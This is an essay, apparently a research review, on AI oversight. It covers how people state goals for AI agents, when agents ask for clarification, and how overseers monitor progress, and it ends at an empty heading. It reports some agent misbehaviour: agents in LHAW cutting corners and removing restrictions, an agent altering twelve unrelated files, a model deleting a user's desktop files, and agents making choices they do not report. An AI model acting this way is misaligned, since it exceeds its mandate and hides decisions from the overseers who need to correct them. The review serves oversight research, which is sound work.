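The other 144 people had the same chat window and document without the panel. They could still state a goal and divide up the work in their messages, but the software didn't prompt them to. Nobody had the panel for the second brief, so any remaining difference between the groups would be carry-over, an effect that lasts after a scaffold is removed.

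| Measure | First brief, with panel | First brief, no panel | Second brief, panel earlier | Second brief, never had panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, minutes | 27.84 | 16.35 | 10.78 | 10.62 |
| Prompt score, out of 39 | not scored | not scored | 14.43 | 11.07 |
| Mental workload, 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 38.0% |
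| Helpfulness of the AI, 1 to 5 | 4.40 | 4.77 | not asked | not asked |
| Feeling of control, 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 4.09 | not asked | not asked |

#### Were the briefs better?

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, scored every brief from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, including the clarity of the recommendation, the quality of the argument and feasibility. People who had the panel scored higher on their first briefs by 0.29 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for sample size). They also scored higher on their second briefs, by 0.21, although they no longer had the panel. Chance could easily explain the drop. The advantage was less than a tenth of a point on both briefs.

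Since a model did the scoring, Kewenig and colleagues also paid people to rate a random fifth of the briefs, and compared the two sets of scores on 107 of them. Agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The human raters found a much larger advantage for the panel than the model did, of 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. The largest difference in their ratings was in feasibility, where panel users scored about a point higher on both briefs. Feasibility covered details such as steps, timelines, responsibilities and how to measure success, which a prompt to break down a task might be expected to produce.

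The human ratings support the direction of the result, so the panel probably did improve the briefs, but the improvement could be anywhere from barely noticeable to substantial. The raters saw the briefs with their formatting, and briefs written with the panel had more headings. The model scored plain text, because headings had influenced its scores in an early trial. The model's scores were also bunched together. Judging by the published relationship between the two sets of scores, this bunching would shrink a human difference of 0.44 to about 0.17. The model's difference on the same briefs was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. With only about fifty rated briefs for each task, the gap between 0.17 and 0.07 could be due to noise or to the headings.

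It is also unclear which part of the panel helped. People who used it spent eleven and a half minutes longer on the first brief. Their work was still better by the same amount after adjusting for time, and the groups did not differ in time spent on the second brief. But the control group was not asked to spend the extra minutes on a printed checklist of five questions, or on thinking about the reader before typing, so the experiment cannot show that AI-generated options are better than such a checklist. It also cannot separate the effect of stating the goal from that of breaking down the task, because everyone with the panel did both.

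#### What people learned about prompting

The researchers scored the messages each participant sent to the AI while writing the second brief for thirteen features. Seven concerned the goal, such as its purpose, audience and criteria for success. The other six concerned the breakdown of the task, such as the order of the steps, how they depend on each other, and who does what.

In the researchers' coding guide, the example prompt "Write about climate change" gets the lowest rating for both goal and breakdown. A request for a persuasive blog post on remote work, for HR managers and under 800 words, gets the top rating for its goal but the lowest for breakdown, because it doesn't divide the task. A series of messages asking for a policy brief for an education minister gets the top rating for both. The user lists the parts in order, later asks for better data in the second argument, and keeps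 the final edit for themselves.

People who had used the panel averaged 14.43 out of 39, compared with 11.07 for those who had not. They scored higher on both stating goals and breaking down the task. The difference was real but modest, and the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. A randomly chosen person who had used the panel would have about a 59% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who had not.

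Both averages are low partly because 119 of the 297 participants pasted in a large piece of the task description instead of writing their own instructions, and the researchers gave them zero. Pasting was slightly less common among people who had used the panel (37%) than among those who had not (44%). The published averages imply that participants who wrote their own instructions scored about 22.8 on average with the panel and 19.7 without it, so the difference in pasting cannot fully explain the panel group's higher average.

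The zeros are a reasonable measure of what people had learned to do for themselves, but a less suitable measure of how well they instructed the AI, because the task description already explained the situation and the purpose of the brief. An overseer who forwards a client's well-written request to an agent has specified the goal quite well without much thought. Still, it is sobering that two in five people gave the AI the assignment more or less unchanged, even though they could earn a bonus for good work.

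A model did this scoring too. Three of the researchers independently coded 60 sets of messages, and the model's scores agreed with their average moderately well on goals and somewhat less well on task breakdown. That check used a simpler version of the scoring than the one used for the 39-point totals.

After the first brief, participants answered thirteen questions about how they had worked. The groups differed reliably on only one, whether they had tried to break the task into smaller steps. On that question, the people with the panel rated themselves about the same as they had before the experiment, while the control group's average fell from 3.83 to 3.24 out of 5. Using an ordinary chat assistant may have led people to skip a step they normally take. But the question before the experiment was about their general habits and the later one was about a single task, so some of the fall could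 come from the wording.

#### What they remembered, and how it felt

Three days later, participants could answer a survey asking what each brief had been about. Those who had used the panel did better on both topics. Fewer than half of the control group could name either one, which may be the more surprising result.

This is the weakest of the main findings. Only 159 people answered, about half of those the researchers hoped to hear from. The two groups dropped out at almost the same rate, and the result held when the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. But the estimates of the effect are very imprecise. For the first topic, the panel multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about five, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 21. Scoring was also lenient, since naming the other brief's topic counted as correct.

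The researchers also did not preregister the study, which would have meant recording their analysis plan before they saw the data. The follow-up survey asked people to write down everything they remembered about the content of their briefs and to tick the benefits they had discussed, but the paper gives results only for the topics. There may be a good reason for that, but without a plan on record, readers cannot rule out that the choice of measure favored the panel. Even people who remembered writing about a four-day week may not have remembered what they recommended.

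The panel's drawbacks are easier to establish. People who had it reported a higher mental workload, and especially found it harder to prompt the AI, manage the tool and keep track of their ideas. They felt more rushed and frustrated. They also rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it, even though the panel was meant to give them more say over the result. The extra workload largely disappeared with the second brief, so it seems to have come from using the panel rather than from lasting tiredness.

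Kewenig and colleagues call this productive friction and conclude that people will tend to decline a helpful tool if it feels unhelpful and they have a choice. User ratings are therefore a poor way to decide whether an oversight form works, since a company that kept the version its customers liked best would have dropped this panel.

Some of the discomfort may have been avoidable. In comments that the researchers did not analyze systematically, some participants objected to having to specify everything at the start in a short time. Others found it hard to choose between goals, such as being persuasive and using emotional appeal, without more expertise. One valued the planning but wanted to refine their first choices later. One would expect these complaints from Driscoll's discoverers. The researchers suggest spreading the questions throughout the work and supporting revision as well as planning.

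### From a writing assistant to an agent

The result could be different for an overseer who delegates a day's work. The participants had a draft within minutes and could correct a poor instruction with their next message. When an agent works unattended for hours, a vague goal may do more damage before anyone notices, which would make a good form more valuable. But an agent that asks for missing detail may make some of the form unnecessary. The experiment does not show which is more likely.

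The participants also received their goals from a written scenario, so they did not have to work out what they themselves wanted, and no client rejected the brief for solving the wrong problem. The scores measure how good a brief was by general standards. It matters more to an overseer that the result is what they would have asked for if they had thought about it properly, and a polished brief may not produce that.

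Carry-over has also been tested only under easy conditions. The second brief came right after the first and asked for another persuasive document about working arrangements. It is unknown whether someone who had used such a panel would write a better instruction days later for a different kind of job. This matters less for oversight than for teaching, because an employer can leave the panel in place.

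It can also be unclear who set the goal, because the panel's options came from an AI model and a busy person can accept a suggested audience, objective and structure with a few clicks. Kewenig and colleagues cite Eunsu Kim and colleagues' analysis of real conversations with AI, which attributed 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped the goal to the model, more than users tended to realize. In the coding guide for the panel experiment, a structure that the AI proposed counted as the participant's own only if the participant changed it, added to it or otherwise actively took it up. An overseer's form could apply the same rule by recording which entries the person wrote, edited, or left exactly as the model suggested.

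## How an agent fills in a goal that was left unclear

Even an overseer who has filled in a form usually gives an agent an incomplete goal. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers hired people to pass on a full set of instructions through a chat window. The people conveyed everything only 34% of the time. They already had the complete instructions, so an overseer who is still working out what they want will probably leave out more.

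Some omissions are harmless because the context supplies what the request leaves out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together don't settle which actions the user wants, so the same wording can be clear in one setting and unclear in another. Suppose a company asks an agent to translate its help pages into Spanish without saying whether the readers are in Mexico or Spain, where some vocabulary differs. If the agent can see that every customer lives in Mexico, nothing important is missing.

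*QuestBench* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for problems that nobody could solve without more information. Its example is a school arithmetic problem that asks how many cups of feed are left for the last meal of the day but omits the number given in the morning. The paper treats ambiguity separately, as a case where each of several possible readings leads to an answer. Ambiguity is probably the greater danger for an overseer, because the agent can finish the job without running into difficulty, for example by producing a complete and fluent translation for the wrong country.

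Sometimes the agent can find the missing detail itself. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with underspecified instructions, gives the example of listing the contents of a folder. If looking doesn't help, the agent can guess, ask, or proceed in a way it can later undo.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the translating agent has looked through the company's files and thinks there is an 80% chance that the readers are in Mexico and a 20% chance that they are in Spain. A wrong guess would take ten hours to correct. Asking would take half an hour, counting the interruption to the overseer and the agent's wait for a reply. Guessing Mexico would therefore take 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours on average, which is longer than asking, so the agent should ask.

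Now suppose it finds a sales report that raises its confidence in Mexico to 97%. Guessing costs 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 hours on average, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should get on with the translation. The general rule is to ask when

> chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

With these costs, the agent should ask whenever its doubt exceeds 5%.

The agent could also make a wrong guess quicker to fix. It might spend twelve minutes listing the words that differ between the two countries, so that switching later would take one hour instead of ten.

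| Choice | Average cost at 80% confidence | Average cost at 97% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 2 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Ask | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Guess, but prepare to switch | 0.4 hours | 0.23 hours |

Preparing to switch is the best choice in both columns, but only because the preparation takes so little time. Some actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo. The agent also needs to tell the overseer which country it assumed while the guess is still easy to reverse.

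Small doubts add up over a long task. An agent that is 97% sure about each of ten unrelated choices has only a 74% chance of getting them all right. If each mistake wastes ten hours, guessing every time wastes three hours on average. A single message with all ten questions is worth sending if it takes less of the overseer's time than that, even though no question alone would have justified an interruption.

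The rule relies on the agent's estimate of its own doubt. Suppose an agent says it is 97% sure in a hundred cases like the translation, but is right in only 80 of them. It never asks, and its mistakes lose 200 hours, while asking every time would have taken 50. An agent that is right 97 times in a hundred but believes it is right only 80 times asks every time and spends 50 hours, while guessing would have lost 30. With these figures, overconfidence wastes 150 hours and underconfidence wastes 20. An overseer can check for overconfidence by having the agent record its confidence at each guess and later counting how many guesses were right.

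The half-hour and ten-hour figures are invented. Real values are hard to find, and *LHAW* leaves measuring users' time and the burden of interruptions to future work.

### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this problem a general mathematical form, now often called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, which assigns a value to what happens. Only the person knows the details of the reward function. The assistant starts with probabilities for the different goals the person might have, and it can learn more from what the person does.

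In the translation example, the hidden detail is the country. The assistant should ask about it if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. An assistant that is certain of its goal has no reason to ask about it and little reason to take notice when the person looks unhappy. The framework's main attraction is that asking and deferring follow from the assistant's uncertainty, so nobody has to add them as separate rules.

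Scaling has been difficult. Most early work used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, in small grid worlds where the goal might be to collect lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, far too many for an assistant to check one by one.

Learning to cooperate is also hard in theory, even for two parties who want the same thing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who have different information and interact repeatedly. It presents efficient methods that, over time, achieve at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the reward of the best joint strategy chosen with hindsight. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problems are the same, and most theorists believe they are different. A particular person and assistant may still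 do much better than the guarantee. The analysis also counts how often the joint strategy changes, because the assistant has to catch up after each change.

A more serious objection here is that the framework assumes the person knows the goal from the start. It draws the reward parameters once, at the beginning, and the person then acts on them. This suits an overseer who knows where the customers live but forgot to mention it, but not the English teacher writing for *Seventeen*, who decided to change his readers' view of English only after he had started planning. An assistant that treated his first notes as evidence of a settled goal would have tried to infer a goal he had not yet formed.

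The agent's starting list of possible goals must also include the right one. If the agent considers only Mexico and Spain but the readers are Spanish speakers in the United States, more evidence may only make it more confident in whichever wrong answer fits better. Assistance games give an agent a good reason to stay uncertain and ask questions, but they are less convincing as a description of an overseer who is still deciding what they want.

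### Whether agents notice what is missing

Language models have historically asked few questions. An earlier analysis of conversation logs, cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that people were 15 times as likely as the models to ask follow-up questions. Those models are now old, but at least some newer ones still ask few questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that models trained to follow instructions often settle on one reading of an unclear query and give a confidently wrong answer.

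Telling the models to ask did not solve the problem in Li and colleagues' experiments. The models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. A vague question can be worse than none. Suppose the translating agent asks whether the overseer has any preferences about style, and the overseer replies that the pages should sound friendly. The agent is still only 80% sure about Mexico. It has spent half an hour asking and would still lose an average of two hours by guessing, so the total is 2.5 hours instead of 2.

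*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests whether programming agents can tell when they need to ask questions. Each agent receives a software problem to fix, either with the full description or with important information removed. Without the full descriptions, an agent that always asked questions would seem good at noticing missing information. The instructions also differ in how strongly they encourage questions. The mildest version tells the agent that it can ask if anything is unclear, a firmer one tells it to check that it has everything it needs before going ahead, and the strongest tells it that asking is critical to success.

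*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* summarizes research on agents given unclear goals. The agents fixed more problems when they could get the missing information through follow-up exchanges, but they still had difficulty detecting that something was missing. If so, an overseer can't rely on offering to answer questions, because the agent may not realize it needs to ask.

An agent that notices a gap also has to work out what to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies programming agents that question a simulated user before starting work. It argues that a good question must concern something likely to affect success and be one the user can answer. Someone who reports that a web page crashes can probably say which browser they were using, but may not know which part of the code failed, so asking about the code would use up their patience without helping the agent.

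*LHAW* examined how agents handled underspecified instructions on long tasks. Some cut corners, some removed restrictions, and some expressed frustration with the user. The researchers also ran tasks repeatedly and compared the agents' final states, to separate harmful gaps from those the agents could fill themselves. An overseer could do the same for short tasks by running an instruction several times. Different results would suggest that the instruction left something open, but identical results would be less informative, since the agent could make the same wrong guess every time.

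#### Training models to ask

Because prompting did not work well, Li and colleagues train models with two kinds of reward. One measures how useful a question is. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. If the reply about friendly style leaves it at 0.2, the reward is zero.

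The other reward concerns whether to ask at all. Each training query is labeled ambiguous or clear, and the model receives a bonus or penalty at the end that depends on this label. Without this reward, a model might learn to ask good questions even when the request is already clear.

Both rewards need either a known correct answer or a reliable label, which ordinary work seldom provides. A model can practice on questions that have them and may carry the skill over to tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a persuasive report or redesigning a website. An overseer would most like to see the skill tested on tasks of this kind.

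*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also rewards questions for recovering missing information. In its example, the agent tries to use a tool, fails because a detail is missing, and then asks for it. Asking after a failure makes sense when, say, a booking system rejects a request without a date. It would not have helped the user whose agent went on to change twelve files after fixing a flaky test, because the agent could make each change without getting an error message that would prompt a question.

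Much of this research uses simulated users or questions with known answers, which makes asking for clarification look easier than it is. A simulated user replies immediately and doesn't lose concentration when interrupted. The strongest agents now available may also be better at noticing unclear goals than the models in these experiments, so an overseer should test the agent they use.

### Who supplies the missing requirements

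If an agent neither asks the overseer about an unclear goal nor leaves the choice to them, it has to supply part of the goal itself. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used a method called CoTrace to measure how often this happens. CoTrace represents a goal as a desired outcome and a set of requirements, each small enough to check separately. For example, the outcome might be a day's itinerary in Manhattan, with a rest stop after lunch as one requirement.

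CoTrace uses language models to go through a conversation in four steps:

1. It identifies the outcomes and divides each message into small actions. An action may shape the goal, carry out work or do neither.
2. It lists the requirements and tracks when someone creates, revises or deletes one.
3. It judges whether each earlier action influenced a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. It adds up the influence of the person and the model.

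The second step produces a history of the requirements much like the goal record that Flower and colleagues' findings support, but CoTrace reconstructs it afterwards. The method was more than 90% accurate in manual checks of sampled conversations.

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The figure of 11% to 26% that Kewenig and colleagues give for the models' share of goal-shaping comes from this analysis. The share varied by type of task, and the models did nearly all of the execution. They seldom influenced the overall objective, but contributed more to its parts and most to individual requirements, often technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment or checks for correctness. In data analysis, the models eventually generated more requirements than the users did.

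A small requirement can matter a great deal, as the choice between Mexican and European Spanish would to the customers, so the 11% to 26% does not show that people remain in charge of everything important. A large share does not show that the model has taken control from users either, because many users would rather not specify every correctness check.

#### Agents said less about their choices

Kim and colleagues also compared the chat conversations with logs of people working with autonomous agents. The table gives the share of requirements that came from the AI system.

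| Task | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.11% | 5.33% |
| Data analysis | 47.03% | 5.56% |
| Planning | 37.74% | 18.35% |

The agent logs came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much older than the agents people use in late 2026. The chat and agent logs also came from different collections, so differences in the users and their requests may explain some of the gap.

A controlled simulation with newer models supports the same pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant in 288 runs. The assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool in half of the runs, and could choose between sending a message and using a tool in the other half. Assistants contributed 42.9% of the requirements when they had to send a message first and 24.5% when they could choose. When they could choose, 70.8% of their messages were reports of what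 they had done, sent after using a tool.

The agents may therefore have made just as many choices but mentioned fewer of them. An agent can choose European Spanish without writing down a requirement that the pages should suit readers in Spain. A message before each important step seems useful mainly because it lets an overseer correct a choice the agent would otherwise not have mentioned. It won't necessarily improve the work, since the number of requirements had essentially no correlation with the quality of the result across the simulations.

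When the researchers encouraged the simulated users to give only loose directions, the share of new requirements that came from the assistants rose from 30.65% to 69.64%. In one case, the user suggested that two navigation problems might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant turned this into several requirements, including that the section should be a single flowing narrative without subheadings, although nobody had asked for that format.

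Users also discover requirements by looking at what a model produces. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had created under the assistant's indirect influence, and 60% followed from a draft or other material that the assistant had provided. The English teacher similarly discovered what he wanted by reading openings he disliked. An early sample page could help an overseer with a half-formed goal more than a question would, because it is often easier to say what is wrong with a page than to describe a good one in advance.

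#### What ten users thought they had contributed

Kim and colleagues then asked ten people to plan a trip with a language model and rate each side's contribution from 1 to 5. The participants rated again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. On average, they lowered the rating for their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points and raised the model's by 0.5.

Participants also changed their ratings of who had shaped the goal, but not in a consistent direction. Ratings of their own share moved by 1 point on average, some up and some down, for a net rise of 0.2. Ratings of the model's share moved by 1.6 points on average, for a net fall of 0.4. These users were unsure how much of the goal was theirs, and the results do not show that they generally took too much credit for it.

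Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had revealed something they had not noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study was very small, and participants may have changed their ratings because a detailed display looked authoritative. Still, an overseer who approves a result shouldn't assume that they approved each choice behind it.

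### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the default "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as listed in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This was a guideline, the weakest kind of default, which context can override without an explicit instruction.

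A version from October of that year shows why assumptions matter with an example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate. Moving the files into a folder would depend on much the same assumption but would be far easier to undo.

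OpenAI published a reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand human intentions so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The first of the new Spec's five values is "Faithfulness to human intent." Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

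*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new Spec covers all three responses to a gap. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should try to satisfy every reading. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection.

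The Spec also limits how far the model may go in inferring what someone wants. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would be substituting its own judgment for theirs. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. In the case of the Spanish pages, 97% confidence gives the agent good reason to write for Mexico, but the overseer still hasn't chosen Mexico, and the agent should say that it made the choice itself.

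OpenAI expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, which would cover the unwanted changes to the twelve files. But it also moved the principle from the root level, the highest in the Spec, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but notes Claude Opus's assessment that it changes little in practice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more emphasis on judgment. It generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and it explains the rules it does include. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where errors are severe, individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. When instructions are unclear, this approach would leave the choice of Spanish to Claude's judgment but might justify a fixed rule that it ask before deleting customer records.

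Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than a rule, so an overseer would be unsure whether the agent will ask for clarification. On unclear instructions, OpenAI and Anthropic seem closer than Mowshowitz's account suggests, since OpenAI also wants judgment where instructions don't cover a case. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

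These documents describe the companies' aims. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Deleting a desktop full of files is plainly wrong, but it is harder to say whether an agent should interrupt someone over a 10% chance of losing two hours' work.

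Phrases such as "as needed" let the model decide when to ask, which is reasonable because the drawbacks of asking and of guessing differ from one overseer to the next. But an agent can't easily tell whether its overseer is free to answer or about to board a plane. A form for assigning work could include a line such as "Ask me before doing anything that would take more than an hour to undo. Otherwise choose, and tell me what you chose."

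## Checking progress against the goal

Even if an agent lists every choice it made, the overseer still has to compare those choices with the goal. This comparison is called monitoring, and people often neglect it even when the work is their own. A monitoring scaffold prompts someone to make the comparison, gives them a place to record the result, and reminds them to respond to it.

Tracy planned to spend an hour solving ten quadratic equations and get at least eight right. A card for half past four might prompt her to write how many she has solved correctly next to the four she should have by then, and what she will change if she is behind. The last prompt is easy to leave out. *AI as a co-regulator* (2026), a theoretical article about AI and self-regulated learning, warns that monitoring without control "produces awareness without adjustment". Tracy could also decide in advance what would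 make her act. People who keep weight off tend to do this by choosing an upper limit, such as a gain of ten pounds.

Dignath, van Ewijk and colleagues (2023), in *Let Learners Monitor the Learning Content and Their Learning Behavior!*, describe two ways such tools might help students. Paying attention to a behavior can change it, which researchers call the reactivity effect. A question can also remind students to do something, such as make a plan when they are asked about one. Both effects act on the person doing the work, so when an agent does the work, a card about the agent helps only if the overseer notices a problem and acts on it.

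### What happens when people track their own progress

Much of the evidence comes from *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Benjamin Harkin, Thomas Webb and colleagues. It covers 138 randomized studies of 19,951 adults. Each study compared a program meant to increase monitoring with a control condition, and measured both how often people monitored their progress and how well they achieved their goals. On average, the programs raised monitoring frequency by 1.98 standard deviations and goal attainment by 0.40.

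The first figure is very large partly because Harkin and colleagues assumed that control groups did no monitoring if they weren't told to. They made this assumption because researchers had seldom measured monitoring in those groups. The effect was 3.34 in studies with such control groups and 0.68 in studies whose control groups did some monitoring.

The effect on goal attainment is modest but fairly robust. It was 0.33 in studies with at least 35 people in each group. A correction for missing studies reduced the effect to 0.19, although this method can correct too much when results vary as much as these did. A true average between 0.2 and 0.4 seems plausible.

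Programs had larger effects when people monitored their progress in public (0.55) or reported the results to someone (0.47) than when they kept the results private (0.19). Effects were also larger when people wrote the results down (0.43) than when they didn't (0.29), perhaps because bad news is harder to ignore on paper. But these comparisons are between different studies, and programs that asked for written records may have differed in other ways.

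What people monitored also mattered. The table separates effects on behavior, such as snacking, from effects on outcomes, such as weight.

| What people monitored | Effect on behavior | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Outcomes | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Neither of the two small effects differed reliably from zero. Someone who counts snacks will probably eat fewer of them, but their weight also depends on meals and exercise. This resembles the earlier finding that a goal helps mainly with the thing it names. An overseer who counts the help pages an agent has translated can tell whether the work is progressing, but would need other evidence, such as customers' questions, to tell whether the pages are useful.

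All but one of the studies were about health, and the exception asked people to monitor how they spent their time. Weight loss accounted for 36% of the sample, and most of the rest concerned matters such as exercise, diabetes and blood pressure. The effect was 0.63 for blood pressure but only 0.30 for weight and 0.23 for diet. People who measure their blood pressure get a clear number to compare with a clear standard, but most people reviewing a draft report or a software change do not.

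Monitoring can also backfire. In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues describe, people who used a meter to track their exposure to ultraviolet light spent more time in the sun, took fewer precautions and got more sunburn than people without one. Perhaps they took a reassuring reading as permission to stay out. A progress display full of green marks might similarly make an overseer less careful.

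### Prompts for learners

Overseeing an AI agent is more like studying than dieting, because students also have to judge the quality of a piece of thinking. Dignath and colleagues pooled 32 studies (3,492 participants) of tools such as learning journals, portfolios and rubrics (lists of criteria for judging work). The tools improved achievement (effect size 0.42), self-regulated learning (0.19) and motivation (0.17). The largest effects came from tools that had students monitor both the material and how they were studying it. Effects also tended to be larger when teachers commented on the entries and students could revise their work immediately.

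Software can also show students the questions. For example, "Which main points haven't you understood yet?" might appear during an online lesson. Guo's (2021) meta-analysis of prompts in computer-based learning, *Using Metacognitive Prompts to Promote Self-Regulated Learning and Academic Performance*, found an effect size of 0.38 for self-regulation and 0.45 for performance.

A larger and more recent meta-analysis, by Herbert Thomann and Viola Deutscher, gives a lower estimate. It covers 68 experiments on digital prompts, including questions, hints and feedback. *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, gives the average effect on learning as 0.39, or 0.22 after correction for publication bias. The effect was 0.41 for high school students, 0.32 for university students and 0.07 for working adults. This is discouraging because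 most overseers are working adults, though the experiments measured learning rather than how well people supervised.

In the same meta-analysis, prompts triggered by something the learner did, such as giving a wrong answer, worked better than prompts that appeared at fixed points. This suggests that an overseer should get an alert when an agent edits a file unrelated to the task, rather than checking every hour. Such an alert would have reached the user with the flaky test at the second file instead of the twelfth.

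Several individual experiments found no benefit to learning:

- Lim (2023), in *Scaffolding Self-Regulated Learning with Advanced Learning Technologies*, compared 35 students who received scaffolds based on what they were doing at the time, 30 who received general ones and 29 who received none. The personalized scaffolds changed what students did the most, but the three groups learned about the same amount.
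- Juříková reports an experiment with 110 Czech undergraduates in which metacognitive prompting did not predict learning outcomes.
- In *Do self-created metacognitive prompts promote short- and long-term effects*, 28 students learned with prompts they had written themselves and 29 learned without any. The prompts had no clear effect on how the students worked or how well they did.

Small experiments like these often miss real effects. If personalized scaffolds improved learning by 0.4 standard deviations, a comparison of 35 students with 29 would fail to detect it about two times in three. The null results are therefore quite compatible with a small average benefit, but they make a large one less likely. They are also somewhat at odds with the University of Göttingen's *Scaffolding through prompts in digital learning*, which describes personalized prompts in Thomann and Deutscher's analysis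 as almost twice as effective as non-personalized ones.

Lim found that the scaffolds changed how students worked but did not make them learn more. Similarly, a monitoring tool that gets overseers to open more logs may not help them find more mistakes.

### Why people misjudge their own work

Prompting someone to compare their work with a standard doesn't help much if they make the comparison badly. Calibration is how closely someone's judgment of their performance matches their actual performance. Dignath and colleagues cite research in which many students were poorly calibrated, and those who did worst on a test were the most likely to overestimate themselves. Students who overestimate their work can stop too soon because they believe they have already met the goal.

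One earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.67 between the grades that school students gave themselves and the grades their teachers gave them. Another found a weaker correlation, of 0.34, between adult learners' self-assessments and their achievement. These findings seem more encouraging, but students can be seriously overconfident even when the correlation is high. Suppose three students score 50, 60 and 70 on a test with a pass mark of 65, and each expects 15 points more than they get. Their predictions correlate perfectly with their scores, yet all three expect to pass and only one does.

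Students judge themselves more accurately when the standards are specific, when they have been trained in self-assessment, and when they get feedback. In a 2015 meta-analysis on writing that Dignath and colleagues summarize, teacher feedback improved students' writing with an effect size of 0.89, compared with 0.62 each for peer feedback and self-assessment training, and 0.38 for computer feedback. The computer programs in those studies were much cruder than current language models, so the last figure is weak evidence of what an AI reviewer could do now.

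People may be especially poorly calibrated when they delegate work they can't do themselves. A lawyer who asks an agent for a contract can check it against years of experience, but a shop owner who asks for the same contract may not recognize a bad clause. Research on weak students gives some reason to worry that the shop owner would also be too confident. But those students weren't judging an AI system's work, and people may be less generous to an agent than to themselves.

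### Avoiding bad news

People sometimes avoid checking their progress even when they could do it easily. In *'The Ostrich Problem'*, Webb, Chang and Benn (2013) use the title phrase to describe how people deliberately avoid or reject information about their progress toward a goal. In a survey they cite, only 10% of British people who worried about their finances every day checked them at least once a month. One person with diabetes described not using their blood glucose meter on days when it was likely to show that they hadn't been strict enough.

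Webb and colleagues explain this as a conflict between motives. People want accurate information and want to improve, but they also want to think well of themselves and keep a consistent self-image. When they expect bad news, the second pair of motives may be stronger. People can also receive the information and refuse to draw the obvious conclusion from it.

*Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?* (Chang, Webb and Benn, 2017) reports that people's most strongly endorsed reasons for avoiding information about their progress included that it would force them to change their beliefs or do something they didn't want to do. An overseer might have the same reasons for not opening an agent's log on a Thursday. If the log shows that the agent misread the task on Monday, the overseer must start again and explain to a client why the work will be late. The overseer's self-image is less at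 stake than a dieter's because the agent did the work, but it is still at stake because the overseer chose the agent and wrote the instruction.

People sometimes fail to monitor their progress for reasons other than avoidance. Webb and colleagues exclude cases where the information is confusing or the goal is vague, and most cases where someone tracks a poor substitute for progress, as when a student counts pages read instead of checking whether they understood them. An overseer who gives up on a 4,000-line log probably needs a clearer display, while one who ignores a one-page summary may need a colleague who expects to hear about its contents.

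It is also sometimes better to monitor less. Beginners who hear mainly about their successes may find it easier to stay motivated, and keeping a detailed diary takes effort that a person may need elsewhere. The first reason matters little for an overseer, since the agent's motivation doesn't depend on what the overseer reads. The second applies fully, because time spent watching an agent reduces the time saved by delegating to it.

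### What a trace should contain

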